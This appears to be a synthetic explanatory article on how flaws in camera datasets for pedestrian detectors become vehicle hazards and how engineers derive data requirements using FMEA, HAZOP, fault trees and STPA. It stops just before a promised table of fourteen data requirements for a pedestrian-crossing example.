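# Deriving data requirements from dataset defects in perception safety analyses

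## How a flaw in the data becomes a hazard

Cars and aircraft increasingly carry software that finds objects such as pedestrians, traffic signs and runways in camera images. The part that learns to do this from examples is called the perception component. To train it to find pedestrians, for example, engineers collect images, mark the pedestrians in them, and run an algorithm that adjusts the component until its output agrees with the marks. A flaw in the images or marks can therefore become a flaw in how the vehicle behaves. To control this risk, safety engineers list the ways a dataset can be wrong, work out what harm each could lead to, and write requirements that the data must meet.

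Suppose a dataset contains no pictures of pedestrians at night. A detector trained on it will miss more people after dark. If the car's automatic braking relies on that detector, the car may not brake when somebody crosses an unlit road, even though no part has broken and the code has no errors.

George, Khalid and colleagues (2026) measured the first half of this chain in *Mitigating Illumination-Induced Domain Shift in Night-Time Pedestrian Detection for Intelligent Vehicles*. They used EuroCity Persons, a collection of 47,300 street images from 31 European cities, to train and test Pedestron, a pedestrian detector, and YOLO, a general-purpose one. They trained both on the daytime images and tested them by day and by night, then trained them further on real night images and tested them at night again. The miss rate is the share of real pedestrians that a detector fails to report. Because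 it depends on how many false alarms the engineers tolerate, they used the log-average miss rate, which averages it over nine settings, from one false alarm per hundred images to one per image. The figures below are for the benchmark's "Reasonable" subset, which leaves out very small and heavily hidden pedestrians.

| Street images used in training | Tested on | Pedestron | YOLO |
|---|---|---|---|
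| Day only | Day | 4% | 4% |
| Day only | Night | 11% | 10% |
| Day, then real night images | Night | 7% | 7% |

By subtraction, the night images recovered four of the seven points that Pedestron lost in the dark, and three of the six that YOLO lost. Some of the remaining loss probably comes from darkness itself, which better data would not fix, since a dim image holds less information about a person. Some may also come from the modest size of the night set (4,000 images).

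Missing a pedestrian in one image does not by itself cause a collision. A camera takes many frames during an encounter (one meeting with one object), and Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023) point out in *STEAM & MoSAFE* that harder braking afterwards can make up for a momentary miss. Misses that persist while the car approaches are more dangerous, and a gap in the data can make them far more likely than the average miss rate suggests. If a detector missed one frame in ten at random, it would miss ten in a row once in ten billion tries. But the conditions that caused the first miss, such as a dark road or the pedestrian's coat, are usually still there for the tenth.

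Crash records are consistent with the second half of the chain but do not prove it. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded US research body, compared cars with and without automatic emergency braking (AEB) for pedestrians. Its *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* (2022) reports that equipped cars had 27 percent fewer pedestrian crashes overall, but no fewer at night on roads without streetlights. IIHS's *Regulators should require pedestrian AEB that works in the dark* (2022) notes that more than a third of fatal pedestrian crashes happen in those conditions. The crash study did not examine training data, and a weak camera or short headlight beams could produce the same pattern.

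Carmakers have improved since then. IIHS's current pedestrian rating covers night as well as day, and the redesigned 2026 Mazda CX-5 earned the top grade, according to FenderBender's *Audi, BMW, Mazda, and Subaru Earn Top Safety Pick+ Awards*. But night data is still scarce for related tasks. Takken and You (2026), in *NightSteps*, found that developers still rely largely on daytime footage to train models that predict whether a pedestrian is about to cross.

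### Why the dataset is part of the specification

Engineers write a specification of what ordinary software must do, and a reviewer can read it and notice omissions. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) observe in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* that machine learning largely replaces such detailed specifications with representative data. They also describe how training works, which explains why an omission in the data matters so much.

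A training set consists of pairs (*x*, *y*). Each *x* is an image, and each *y* is its label: for a detector, a bounding box around every object and a class name such as "pedestrian" or "stop sign". The unknown true rule connecting images to labels is *f*. Training searches for a function *h* that approximates *f*, and it does so by reducing a loss, a number that grows as the output of *h* moves away from the labels. Most losses average over the examples. If a share *p* of the examples come from the night, the average splits in two:

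loss = (1 − *p*) × (average loss by day) + *p* × (average loss at night)

When *p* is zero, the night term vanishes, so the loss is the same whether the component detects every pedestrian in the dark or none. The component may still perform tolerably at night, because people under streetlights look something like people by day (the detectors in the table did not fail completely), but this is a by-product of learning from daytime data. A wrong label has a more direct effect because it raises the loss when the component gives the right answer.

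The images and labels define what a written specification otherwise would, including what counts as a pedestrian and in which conditions the component has to find one.

### Three kinds of dataset defect

A dataset defect is a property of a dataset that can make the trained component unsafe or its test results misleading. Paterson and colleagues' worked example, a stop-sign detector for British roads, includes a defect of each kind.

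- **Coverage defect:** a condition that occurs in operation is missing from the data or too rare in it. In the stop-sign example too few images showed heavy rain, and the remedy was to add synthetic ones.
- **Labelling defect:** an annotation is missing, wrong, imprecise or inconsistent with the labelling rules. The rule for stop signs is that the box must contain the entire sign even when something hides part of it, so a box around only the visible half is a defect.
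- **Representativeness defect:** the data differ from real use in sensor, place, population or frequency. The stop-sign images came from Germany, and some showed signs that do not apply in Britain.

Coverage and representativeness are easy to confuse, but improving one can worsen the other. If a team collects half its images at night, its dataset will have good coverage of night driving. But if the cars do a tenth of their driving at night, the dataset overrepresents night, and an average score over it will not predict performance on the road.

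### Development data and verification data

What a defect does depends on which dataset it sits in. Paterson and colleagues separate three. Engineers train the component on development data, compare candidate models on internal test data, and check the model they have chosen on verification data, which people independent of the development should collect and manage. (Elsewhere in machine learning "validation data" often means the images for tuning a model, a different use of the word from the one in safety standards.)

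A defect in development data makes the component worse. For example, the detectors that never trained on the night street images miss 10 or 11 percent when run on night images, which a sound test would expose.

A defect in verification data makes the test result wrong without changing the component. If George and colleagues had tested only by day, they would have recorded 4 percent and seen no sign of trouble. Including a few night images would hardly have helped. For illustration, we can treat Pedestron's two figures, 4 percent by day and 11 percent at night, as plain miss rates and assume a limit of 5 percent. If one pedestrian in twenty in the verification data appears at night, the overall rate is 0.95 × 4 + 0.05 × 11, or about 4.4 percent, and the detector passes even though it misses people in the dark at more than twice the permitted rate. It would fail only if more than about one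 pedestrian in seven appeared at night. Safety engineers therefore need separate results for each condition that matters, and enough examples of each for the result to be meaningful.

Labelling defects in verification data can make a detector's score too high or too low. If a pedestrian is unlabelled, the test records no miss when the detector overlooks her and a false alarm when it finds her.

The two kinds of defect tend to occur together, because teams often cut all their datasets from one collection. Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*, describe the common practice of splitting images so that the training and test parts have the same proportions of labels and conditions. This is sensible for comparing models, but it copies every gap in the collection into the test data. They also warn of leakage, where neighbouring frames of one video, or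 images of the same streets, end up in both parts and inflate the score. If both parts lack night images, the component is weak in the dark and the test cannot show it. This is a good reason to repair verification data early, because until it includes night images, nobody can tell whether adding them to the development data has helped.

### The terms and standards involved

The **operational design domain (ODD)** is the set of conditions in which a system's makers intend it to operate, such as divided highways with clear lane markings at moderate speed. Whether missing data is a defect depends on the ODD. For example, a lack of night images is a defect if the ODD includes night driving, but harmless if the system reliably switches itself off at dusk.

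Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) uses a worksheet with columns for each way of failing, its causes, its effects and the controls against it, often with ratings for severity and likelihood. When the method is applied to datasets, each row describes one defect and its consequences. Abbaspour and colleagues say FMEA gives detailed, usable findings but can miss failures caused by several factors interacting.

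A **safety case** is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The argument divides a broad claim into narrower ones until evidence can support each directly. For example, the claim that a detector finds pedestrians well enough at night might rest on one claim about the development data and another about the test results.

**SOTIF and triggering conditions.** Safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), the subject of the standard ISO 21448, is freedom from unreasonable risk caused by functional insufficiencies. A separate standard, ISO 26262, covers faults such as a broken wire. A triggering condition is a condition in a scene that activates an insufficiency and leads to hazardous behaviour. In the opening example, the insufficiency is a poor detection rate in the dark, the triggering condition is a person on an unlit road, and the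 hazardous behaviour is the failure to brake. The dataset defect is a cause of the insufficiency.

Triggering conditions can be hard to guess. *High-Visibility Clothes Are 'Invisible' to Autobrake Systems, Says IIHS* (Smith, 2025) reports night tests in which a Honda and a Mazda hit dummies wearing reflective strips, although both cars at least slowed for a dummy in black. IIHS could only speculate about the reason. An engineer listing data requirements might well have included dark clothing but omitted reflective clothing, which is designed to make people visible.

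Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS) is a University of York method, set out in a paper by Paterson and colleagues, for building a safety case for a learned component. Its six stages run from defining the component's role to installing it in the vehicle, and one is devoted to data.

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), is a specification for AI in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. ISO already lists it for revision. In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) describe it as a complement to ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, not a replacement for either. They stress its emphasis on two-way links between each safety requirement on the AI and the matching requirements on its dataset.

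### The task from start to finish

The analysis begins by setting performance limits, because a defect matters only if it can make the component violate one. Paterson and colleagues ask how many stop signs a vehicle could miss per thousand miles and still match a careful human driver, then consider how many signs it will meet in that distance and how many frames it needs to recognise each one. They conclude that the component must correctly detect the sign in 95 percent of frames in which one stands within 80 metres. If engineers pool the frames from all signs, however, a detector could meet this limit and still miss one sign in twenty in every frame where it appears, which is the persistent kind of miss that Czarnecki and Kuwajima describe.

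Once the limits are set, engineers look for defects in the data that could cause them to be broken and record each defect as a row in a table. For missing night images, the row lists the gap in the data, the extra missed detections after dark that result, and the hazard they lead to, a car that does not brake.

Each row then leads to one or more data requirements, which are testable statements of what a dataset must contain or how accurate it must be. Each requirement must reflect what makes the defect in that row dangerous. Abbaspour and colleagues, in their dataset paper, give a sample requirement of at least 10,000 images, all fully annotated. A dataset of 11,000 fully annotated daytime photographs would meet it, even if the hazard arises only at night.

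The next step is to show that the data meet the requirement and that meeting it has had the intended effect. Counting images is rarely enough to show both. George and colleagues also tried to fill the night gap by using three image generators to turn daytime pictures into night ones. Further training on images from their own generator lowered Pedestron's night miss rate from 11 to 9 percent, but images from the other two, which they ran with default settings, raised it to 14 and 28 percent. All three sets would have met a requirement that specified only the number of night images, including the two that made the detector worse.

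In the last step, a reviewer checks the trace, which is the recorded chain of links from hazard to row to data requirement to evidence. This review has to be repeated because a new camera, a wider ODD or a crash report can invalidate a conclusion that was sound when the engineers reached it. If the manufacturer later allows the system to operate in snow, the engineers can use the trace to find which limits, rows and test results they have to reopen.

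## Finding dataset defects and writing them as worksheet rows

Engineers can write a requirement only against a defect that somebody has thought of, so they start by looking for defects. They can take the properties a good dataset should have and ask how their own data might lack each one, which helps them notice what is missing. They can also follow the data from the collection request to the final test and ask what could go wrong at each step, so they can see whose work has to change.

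### Searching by property

For road vehicles, the usual starting point is ISO/PAS 8800. Its clause on data covers dataset safety analysis directly before the development of dataset requirements, but in practice the two activities alternate. As Abbaspour and colleagues describe, a team begins by translating the safety requirements on the AI, and each aspect of the ODD, into requirements on the data. ISO then recommends a safety analysis of the requirements, of the dataset's design (the plan for what to collect or generate, and how) and of its implementation, when the team gathers and labels the images. Each analysis can lead to further requirements. A forgotten condition is easy to add while the dataset is still only a plan, but wrong labels can be found only after labelling has begun.

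Abbaspour and colleagues list nine properties from the standard for the team to examine: accuracy, completeness, correctness, independence, integrity, representativeness, temporality, traceability and verifiability. They suggest using a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method that began in chemical plants, to turn a property into a list of possible defects. A HAZOP team combines a quantity, such as the flow in a pipe, with guidewords such as "no" and "less" to prompt ideas about what could go wrong. For datasets, Abbaspour and colleagues name the guidewords "no", "less" and "wrong".

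The table applies those three words to all nine properties for a pedestrian detector. The defects are examples, and the questions paraphrase the properties instead of giving ISO's definitions.

| Property | No | Less | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy:** how close are the boxes to the people? | Annotators record that a person is present but not where | Boxes around distant people are loose | A calibration error shifts every box to the left |
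| **Completeness:** do the data fill every required condition and field? | No pedestrians at night | Few pedestrians close to the car | Night images that show only empty roads |
| **Correctness:** are the labels true? | A pedestrian has no label | One label covers a group of five | A pedestrian carries the label "cyclist" |
| **Independence:** do training and test data have separate sources? | Neighbouring frames of one video appear in both | Different videos, but the same streets and weather | The team splits files by name, but one drive has two names |
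| **Integrity:** have the data stayed intact? | A failed transfer leaves files empty | Heavy compression erases distant people | An export attaches each label to the next frame |
| **Representativeness:** do the data resemble real use? | No images from a country where the car is on sale | Children are rarer than on real roads | The camera sat higher than it does in the production car |
| **Temporality:** are the dates and timing right? | Images have no capture date | Few images postdate the arrival of electric scooters | Camera and laser scanner clocks disagree, so boxes trail behind moving people |
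| **Traceability:** can engineers find where an item came from? | No record of the camera | The record names the drive but not the annotator | The record names an outdated version of the labelling rules |
| **Verifiability:** can somebody check the data? | No lighting tag, so nobody can count night images | Reviewers check too few labels to estimate an error rate | Reviewers compare labels with the output of the tool that produced them |

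Different prompts can lead to the same defect. For example, an unlabelled pedestrian could go under correctness or completeness, and either works. Most of the defects found fit the three kinds already defined. Completeness mainly yields coverage defects, and accuracy and correctness yield labelling defects. A lack of independence is a representativeness defect in the verification data, because the detector will be used on streets that were not in its training data.

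The last two properties differ from the others because a defect in them can matter without making the detector worse. If a lighting tag is missing, for example, the team cannot tell whether it has night images. Such a defect should have a row whenever a safety-relevant requirement depends on the missing record.

Guidewords devised for pipes and valves need some adaptation for cameras. Molloy (2022) adapts established safety-analysis methods to perception systems, gives reasons for choosing particular sets of guidewords, and illustrates the result with a partial analysis of a road vehicle. The choice of guidewords matters because a team tends to find only the failures they suggest. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) gives an example in its *Data Safety Guidance* (2026). During a HAZOP in 2020, the facilitator realised that the team, using the club's own guidewords, had overlooked several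 ways of failing, including a flood of data overloading the system and the effects of detecting and rejecting bad data for a long time.

Dataset pipelines reject data too. If a filter discards dark or blurred frames as poor quality, it will mostly discard night images. Each rejection looks reasonable, and the coverage defect shows only when somebody counts the remaining frames. None of the three guidewords directly covers this defect, so "rejected" is worth adding to the list, along with "more" for thousands of near-identical frames from one traffic jam. SCSC has itself added the guideword "insufficient" and a property it calls "Goldilocks", for when the amount of data must be neither too large nor too small.

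SCSC's guidance covers safety-related data of all kinds, from railway signal layouts to medical images, and lists 24 data properties. It treats the loss of a property as the usual source of a hazard, and whether a property has been lost depends on how the data is used. A 2019 street photograph may be recent enough for learning what pedestrians look like but too old for learning which vehicles share the road with them.

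Past accidents are another source of candidates. SCSC (2025) sorts several dozen incidents by the data property that was lost. In 2006 the crew of Comair Flight 5191, working from out-of-date airport charts, tried to take off from the wrong runway, and 49 people died. A team building a sign detector could ask which signs have changed since the images were taken. In 2020 an Excel file cut off a list of Covid-19 test results after 65,536 records. An import tool that truncated an image list the same way would drop the last entries, perhaps all the images from the last winter of driving. For conditions outside the vehicle, the SOTIF search for triggering conditions supplies many more candidates.

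### Searching by pipeline step

Factories already use process FMEA for the other search, with a team filling in the worksheet for a production line one step at a time. *Introducing the ML FMEA* (Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, 2025) treats machine learning as such a line, with the trained model as its product. Most of its authors work at Torc Robotics, which develops self-driving trucks. They note that machine-learning experts typically know the remedies already, but apply them when a model performs poorly rather than as part of a plan to prevent failures.

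Schmitt and colleagues' line has eleven steps: collect data requests, collect data, ingest data (import the recordings into storage), validate data, preprocess data, train the model, tune it, analyse it, deploy it, validate it, and analyse feedback from its use. Dataset defects can arise in the first five steps, and the tenth, model validation, depends on the verification data. The table gives one failure for each of these six steps, with the remedy they suggest.

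| Step | Example of a failure | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Collect data requests | The request comes late and the season has changed | State place, season, time of day and precipitation in the request |
| Collect data | The images do not match the intent of the request | Automate collection and monitor it |
| Ingest data | The network loses data packets, leaving gaps | Buffer and resend; compare with another sensor |
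| Validate data | Dust or moisture on a lens distorts the images | Compare readings with a recorded baseline |
| Preprocess data | Poor handling of missing values introduces bias | Standardise the cleaning procedure |
| Validate model | The test set is unrepresentative, or derives from the training data | Test in the real world; collect an independent set |

One worksheet template comes with the steps, failure modes, causes and controls already filled in. For preprocessing, the failure mode is insufficient processing. The template lists poor handling of missing values as a cause under the guideword "missing", with a standard cleaning procedure as the control. Under "incorrect", it lists wrong scaling of the data. The team using the template adds the effect on the wider system, ratings for severity, occurrence and detection, recommended actions, and the name of the person responsible.

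The template is a good checklist but a poor source of data requirements, because its entries would fit almost any project. For example, "Incomplete or insufficient data collected" describes both a dataset without night images and one without wheelchair users, and a team cannot test a dataset for insufficiency in general. The template also pairs some failures with remedies that may not fix them. For wrong scaling, it lists automated feature engineering (software that constructs the inputs a model learns from), which would not necessarily correct a wrong scale factor. A team has to replace each general entry with a defect and a condition specific to its detector.

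The eleven steps don't include labelling. The nearest mention is a method for cleaning up faulty labels, under preprocessing. This is a serious omission for a pedestrian detector, since the labels define what the detector should find. *The ML FMEA in Action* (Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) adds a new "Step 5" for constructing ground truth, the labels that training and testing treat as correct. For systems that learn by trial and error, this step covers the reward signals. The paper also adds a "Step Zero", in which the team defines the problem and analyses the hazards of the whole system. Severity ratings depend on Step Zero because images alone don't show whether a missed pedestrian means a missing icon on a display or a car that fails to brake.

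The 2025 paper left a demonstration of the method's benefits to future work. In 2026, Schmitt and colleagues illustrated the two new stages with applications to an autonomous vehicle and a humanoid robot. They had found in practice that the traditional FMEA criteria were ambiguous when teams applied them to machine learning, so they wrote new criteria for rating severity, occurrence and detection. They also mapped the worksheets to ISO/PAS 8800, ISO 21448 and other standards, which lets a team reuse a worksheet as evidence in a safety case. The illustrations support the claim that engineers can use the method on quite different machines. Finding out whether it leads to detectors that miss fewer people would require comparing projects that used it with similar projects that did not.

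### One format for every row

A row that leads to a data requirement needs more than the template's columns. The format below has ten fields:

- **Identifier:** a short code, with a prefix for the kind of defect (COV, LAB or REP), so that requirements and test reports can refer to the row.
- **Pipeline step:** where the defect enters, which also indicates who can prevent it.
- **Defect:** what is wrong with the data, in words that somebody could check against the images.
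- **Condition:** the situation on the road in which the defect matters.
- **Effect on the detector** and **effect on the vehicle**, in separate fields.
- **Severity:** a rating of the worst credible harm, from 1 (barely noticeable) to 10 (death or serious injury).
- **How it would be noticed:** the test or check that would reveal the defect before release.
- **Data requirement:** the testable statement that addresses the defect.
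- **Evidence:** what will show that the data meet the requirement and that the detector has improved.

The next table shows three invented worksheet rows for a car with automatic emergency braking. It is transposed, so each column is one worksheet row.

| Field | Coverage | Labelling | Representativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | COV-1 | LAB-1 | REP-1 |
| Pipeline step | Collect data requests | Construct ground truth | Collect data |
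| Defect | Development data contain no pedestrians on unlit roads | Annotators leave out pedestrians when a parked car hides more than half of the body | Verification images come from a prototype camera with finer resolution than the production camera |
| Condition | A pedestrian crosses an unlit road at night | A pedestrian steps out between parked cars | A pedestrian is far ahead and the car is near the top speed of its ODD |
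| Effect on the detector | Misses more pedestrians in the dark | Learns to treat half-hidden people as background | None, but the test overstates how well it finds distant people |
| Effect on the vehicle | Brakes late or not at all | Brakes only when the person is in full view | Starts braking too late to stop |
| Severity | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| How it would be noticed | A separate miss rate for unlit roads, if the verification data include them | A second annotator labels a sample without seeing the first labels | Both cameras record the same scenes and engineers compare the miss rates |
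| Data requirement | Development data contain at least *N* encounters with pedestrians on unlit roads | No more than *L* in 1,000 pedestrians lack a label, counted separately for those more than half hidden | Every verification image comes from the production camera in its production position |
| Evidence | Count of encounters by lighting tag; night miss rate before and after adding the data | Result and size of the second annotator's sample; miss rate for half-hidden people | Camera serial numbers in the image records; miss rate on the new images |

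*N* and *L* are placeholders. The requirements in COV-1 and LAB-1 cannot be tested until the team derives both numbers from the detector's performance limits.

Each row has one defect and one condition. Suppose labels for half-hidden pedestrians, the defect in LAB-1, are also missing from images of bus stops. People stepping out from behind a bus need their own row, because the car may be travelling faster and the permitted number of missing labels may be lower. A row is specific enough if a colleague who knows nothing else about the project can read its defect and condition fields, go through the images and decide whether the defect is there.

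The pipeline step in COV-1 is the request rather than the collection, because the form had no line for time of day and the drivers may have collected exactly what was requested. Sending them out again at night would repair this dataset, but the team would probably repeat the mistake in the next one unless it also changed the form.

REP-1 affects verification data, so it inflates the test results without changing the detector. In such a row, "none" is often the right entry for the effect on the detector, and the effect on the vehicle comes from the decision to release the detector.

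### Whether a defect is a failure mode or a cause

An FMEA worksheet lists failure modes (the ways something can fail) and their causes in separate columns, and experts have placed dataset defects in both.

Those who call dataset defects causes start from what happens on the road, where the detector fails and the dataset isn't present. According to SCSC's guidance, data strictly speaking can neither cause nor prevent harm. UL Solutions, a safety testing and certification company, explains ISO/PAS 8800's causal model with the example of a training dataset that lacks a type of object, such as a kind of animal, because the specification was inadequate. In that model, the gap in the data is a root cause of the detector's poor performance.

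The opposite view comes from manufacturing. A process FMEA assesses each step by what it passes on to the next. If collecting images is a step, then a collection without night images is a way that step failed, just as a cracked weld is a way for welding to fail. The cause is earlier, in the request form. Schmitt and colleagues cite ISO/TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety, in support of a process FMEA for training. But even they classify "poor handling of missing values" inconsistently, as a potential failure in their account of preprocessing and as a cause in their template.

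Much of the disagreement arises because someone analysing the detector will see missing night images as a cause, while someone analysing the pipeline will see them as a failure. If the missed pedestrian is the failure mode, the worksheet lists dozens of causes under one entry, and a data requirement for any one of them is easy to lose. If the defect is the failure mode, every defect has its own row, requirement and evidence, although the same missed pedestrian appears repeatedly in the effects. The ten-field format takes the second approach because its purpose is to produce data requirements. Engineers can sort the rows by the effect on the vehicle to see everything that could lead to one hazard.

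The "cause" view is right that removing one cause may not remove the effect, as Pedestron's partial recovery after training on night images showed. The evidence field in COV-1 therefore requires the night miss rate as well as a count of images.

### Whether the scores mean anything for data

A large project may produce hundreds of rows, and the team needs to know which to deal with first. FMEA traditionally ranks them by risk priority number. The team rates how severe each failure is, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect, typically from 1 to 10, and multiplies the three ratings. A high detection rating means that the failure is likely to go undetected. In 2025 Schmitt and colleagues used these standard columns unchanged.

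In a factory, the occurrence rating has a plain meaning because the line makes thousands of parts and somebody can count the bad ones. A dataset is more like a single part. It either contains pedestrians on unlit roads or it does not, and once somebody has checked, there is no frequency to estimate. Engineers who rate occurrence anyway may be rating different things. For COV-1, one might rate how likely the team's procedures are to leave out night images, and choose 3. Another might rate how much of the night data is missing, which is all of it, and choose 10. A third might rate how often cars meet pedestrians on unlit roads, and choose 6. With a severity of 10 and a detection rating of 4, the products are 120, 400 and 240. (All the ratings in this discussion are invented for illustration.) The team could argue about the ranking without noticing that its members had rated different things.

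Labelling defects fit the factory model better, because annotators produce labels in large numbers and a second annotator can estimate how many are wrong. An occurrence rating for LAB-1 could therefore be based on a measured error rate, though a team that has measured the rate can write it in the row instead.

An engineer might give COV-1 a low detection rating because a night test would expose the problem, but the same request form may have kept night images out of both the development and verification data. The engineer therefore has to examine the verification data before rating the detection of a defect in development data. If the defect is in the verification data, there may be no later check before customers drive the car.

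Even with sound ratings, the product can mislead. The two rows below have the same one.

| Defect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators leave out half-hidden pedestrians, so the car brakes late (LAB-1) | 10 | 2 | 4 | 80 |
| Boxes around nearby pedestrians are slightly too wide, so the icon on the driver's display flickers | 2 | 8 | 5 | 80 |

A team that worked through its rows in order of the product would treat a possible death and a flickering icon as equally urgent, and if it acted only on products above 100, it would address neither. The ratings shouldn't be multiplied because they are ranks. A severity of 10 is not simply five times as bad as a severity of 2, so a lower frequency rating can't make up for the difference.

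Defenders of scoring can reply that the ratings force people to discuss each row, and that better definitions would remove much of the confusion. Schmitt and colleagues attempted such definitions in the tailored criteria they published in 2026. These should help two teams mean the same thing by a 4, but as long as the ratings are multiplied, a low occurrence rating can still offset a fatal severity rating. Under SCSC's guidance, the team instead combines severity with likelihood into a data safety assurance level, which determines how rigorous the evidence must be. SCSC also encourages each project to develop its own way of combining them, so a team could require the strictest evidence for any defect that might kill somebody, however unlikely it seemed.

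Of the severity, occurrence and detection ratings, the ten-field format keeps only severity. Instead of scoring occurrence, the team uses the condition field to describe a situation whose frequency it can measure on real roads. Instead of scoring detection, it has to name a check. The team handles the most severe rows first, but severity does little to rank the rows for an emergency braking system, because almost every row that ends in a missed pedestrian has a severity of 10, as all three examples do. Among those, the rows for which nobody can yet name a working check come first, because the team cannot know how bad they are.

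### What a row-by-row analysis overlooks

An FMEA handles combinations of defects badly because each row has a single defect. In a fault tree analysis (FTA), engineers instead start with a hazard and work back to the events that could produce it, joining them with AND where several must happen together and with OR where one is enough. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), they draw the system as a set of controllers, which may be people or software, and ask how each command could be unsafe because it is missing, given when it should not be, or badly timed. The limitations in the table come from Abbaspour and colleagues, who compare FTA and STPA with HAZOP and FMEA.

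| Method | Starting point | What it adds to an FMEA | Limitations |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAZOP | A property and a guideword | Defects nobody had on a list | Laborious, qualitative, reliant on expert judgement |
| FMEA | A step or component that could fail | | Long; can miss failures that interact |
| FTA | A known hazard | Combinations of defects and shared causes | Somebody must already know the hazard; the trees become complex |
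| STPA | Commands and feedback | Hazards that arise although every step met its specification | Needs expertise; produces many scenarios that are hard to rank |

A fault tree for night driving shows how an FMEA can miss a combination of defects. The hazard is that the developer releases a detector that misses pedestrians in the dark. This requires that the detector is weak at night AND that the test fails to reveal the weakness. In the worksheet, each defect can look tolerable on its own. Engineers may accept the gap in the development data because they expect the night test to expose the problem, and accept the gap in the verification data because it does not make the detector worse.

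Suppose the team estimates a one in ten chance of each gap. If the gaps were independent, the chance of both would be one in a hundred. But if the drivers who collected all the images went home at dusk, that one decision created both gaps, and they always occur together. The chance of both is then one in ten, and the test offers no protection. Drawing the tree down to its lowest level shows the shared cause, because "collection drives end at dusk" appears under both branches. The team can then add a row for the collection schedule and require separately planned drives for the verification data.

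STPA is most useful where data keep flowing after release. Abbaspour and colleagues describe a process called a data flywheel, in which software flags likely detector mistakes in vehicles on the road, annotators relabel those images, and engineers retrain and redeploy the detector. If the software flags an image only when the detector is unsure, a pedestrian the detector misses with complete confidence triggers no flag, and the image never returns for relabeling. An engineer checking the pipeline for failures may find nothing to write down, because the recordings are intact, the labels are correct, and every step meets its specification.

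An engineer using STPA would ask when the command "retrain on this case" could be missing even though it was needed, and would find the confident misses. The engineer can then add this finding to the worksheet as an ordinary row. The pipeline step is feedback analysis, the defect is that returned images contain only cases in which the detector was unsure, and the data requirement is that some returned images come from randomly chosen moments of driving, whether or not the software flagged them.

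## From row to requirement: pedestrians at a crossing

The placeholder numbers in a worksheet row have to come from what the vehicle must do. *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020) works down from one requirement on a self-driving car to fourteen requirements on its data, then checks a public dataset against all fourteen. The team, from Bosch and the University of York, noted that there was no established way to assure a learned component at the time. AMLAS, which Hawkins and Paterson helped to develop, and ISO/PAS 8800 have appeared since.

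They did not use a dataset worksheet, so the rows below are a reconstruction. The arithmetic that checks their figures is also not theirs, except where noted.

### From the vehicle to the detector

In the scenario, a self-driving car approaches a pedestrian crossing in a British town. Its ODD covers UK roads in daylight and variable weather. A stereo camera (two lenses side by side) above the rear-view mirror takes 30 images a second, each 1,280 by 960 pixels, and a neural network draws a box around every pedestrian it finds. For simplicity, people in the scenario cross the road only at the crossing.

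The vehicle requirement is that the car stops at the crossing if a pedestrian is crossing. It would apply whether or not the car used machine learning. Gauerhof and colleagues mention that another requirement might be not to stop unnecessarily, but they leave it out. From the first requirement they derive five for the detector:

- **RQ1:** when the car is 50 metres from the crossing, the detector identifies the pedestrians on or close to it, in their correct positions.
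- **RQ1.1:** in a sequence of frames, it misses no pedestrian in more than one frame in five.
- **RQ1.2:** it places each pedestrian within 50 centimetres of the true position.
- **RQ2:** it does this in every situation that the car may meet within the ODD.
- **RQ3:** it also does this when other components fail in defined ways, for example when the camera lens is scratched.

"Close" means within one metre of the crossing. The car assumes that everyone within that distance intends to cross, which will cause some needless stops, and that anyone further away will not cross before it arrives.

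RQ1.1 allows the detector to miss one frame in five because the car's computer may be too slow to find every object in every frame, and the component that receives the detections ignores changes lasting a single frame. This reasoning works only if the misses are isolated. Suppose the car has 45 frames to recognise a pedestrian. If "one in five" is an average over the whole sequence, the detector may miss nine frames in a row, during which a car at 60 km/h travels five metres. If it means at most one miss in any five consecutive frames, the longest gap is one frame. The second reading fits the justification, and a requirement should state it explicitly.

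### Whether 50 metres is the right distance

The 50 metres is based on the car's stopping distance. Gauerhof and colleagues assume a top speed of 60 km/h and comfortable braking that slows the car by roughly 20 km/h every second on a damp road, and conclude that it needs around 50 metres to stop.

At that rate the car stops in three seconds. Its average speed while braking is 30 km/h, or 8.3 metres per second, so it travels 25 metres, not 50. A car that continued at 60 km/h for three seconds would cover 50 metres, so the original figure may have been calculated without the deceleration.

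The discrepancy is on the safe side. It leaves 25 metres, or 1.5 seconds at 60 km/h, to collect enough frames, run the detector, decide to stop and build up brake pressure. Human drivers need about as long just to notice a hazard and react. Brake's *New figures show Highway Code falls short on stopping distances* gives an average of 1.5 seconds, from a literature review that the road safety charity commissioned, while Britain's Highway Code assumes 0.67 seconds.

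Gentler braking uses up the margin quickly:

| Speed lost each second | Braking distance from 60 km/h | Remainder of the 50 m | Time left for everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 25 m | 25 m | 1.5 s |
| 15 km/h | 33 m | 17 m | 1.0 s |
| 10 km/h | 50 m | none | none |

Braking at 20 km/h per second is firm for a comfortable stop. The Highway Code table reproduced in Driving Theory 4 All's *Learning to drive* gives a braking distance of 24 metres from 64 km/h, or about 24 km/h per second, which is only slightly harder. For normal driving, the Highway Code's *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders* advises braking early and lightly. A car braking this way might need the whole 50 metres to stop, and would have to recognise the pedestrian before it started braking.

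The assumed speed, however, is cautious. The usual limit in built-up areas is 48 km/h in England and Scotland and 32 km/h in Wales, unless signs show otherwise. From 48 km/h, a vehicle braking at 20 km/h per second stops in 16 metres, which leaves just over 2.5 seconds.

The detection distance determines how small the pedestrians in the collected images must be. If the manufacturer raised the top speed to 80 km/h and kept the same braking rate and 1.5 seconds, the detector would have to work at 78 metres, and a dataset that was adequate for 50 metres would have a coverage defect.

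### Fourteen requirements under four headings

Gauerhof and colleagues group their data requirements under the headings relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, the same four that AMLAS uses. The table paraphrases the requirements and gives the reason for each.

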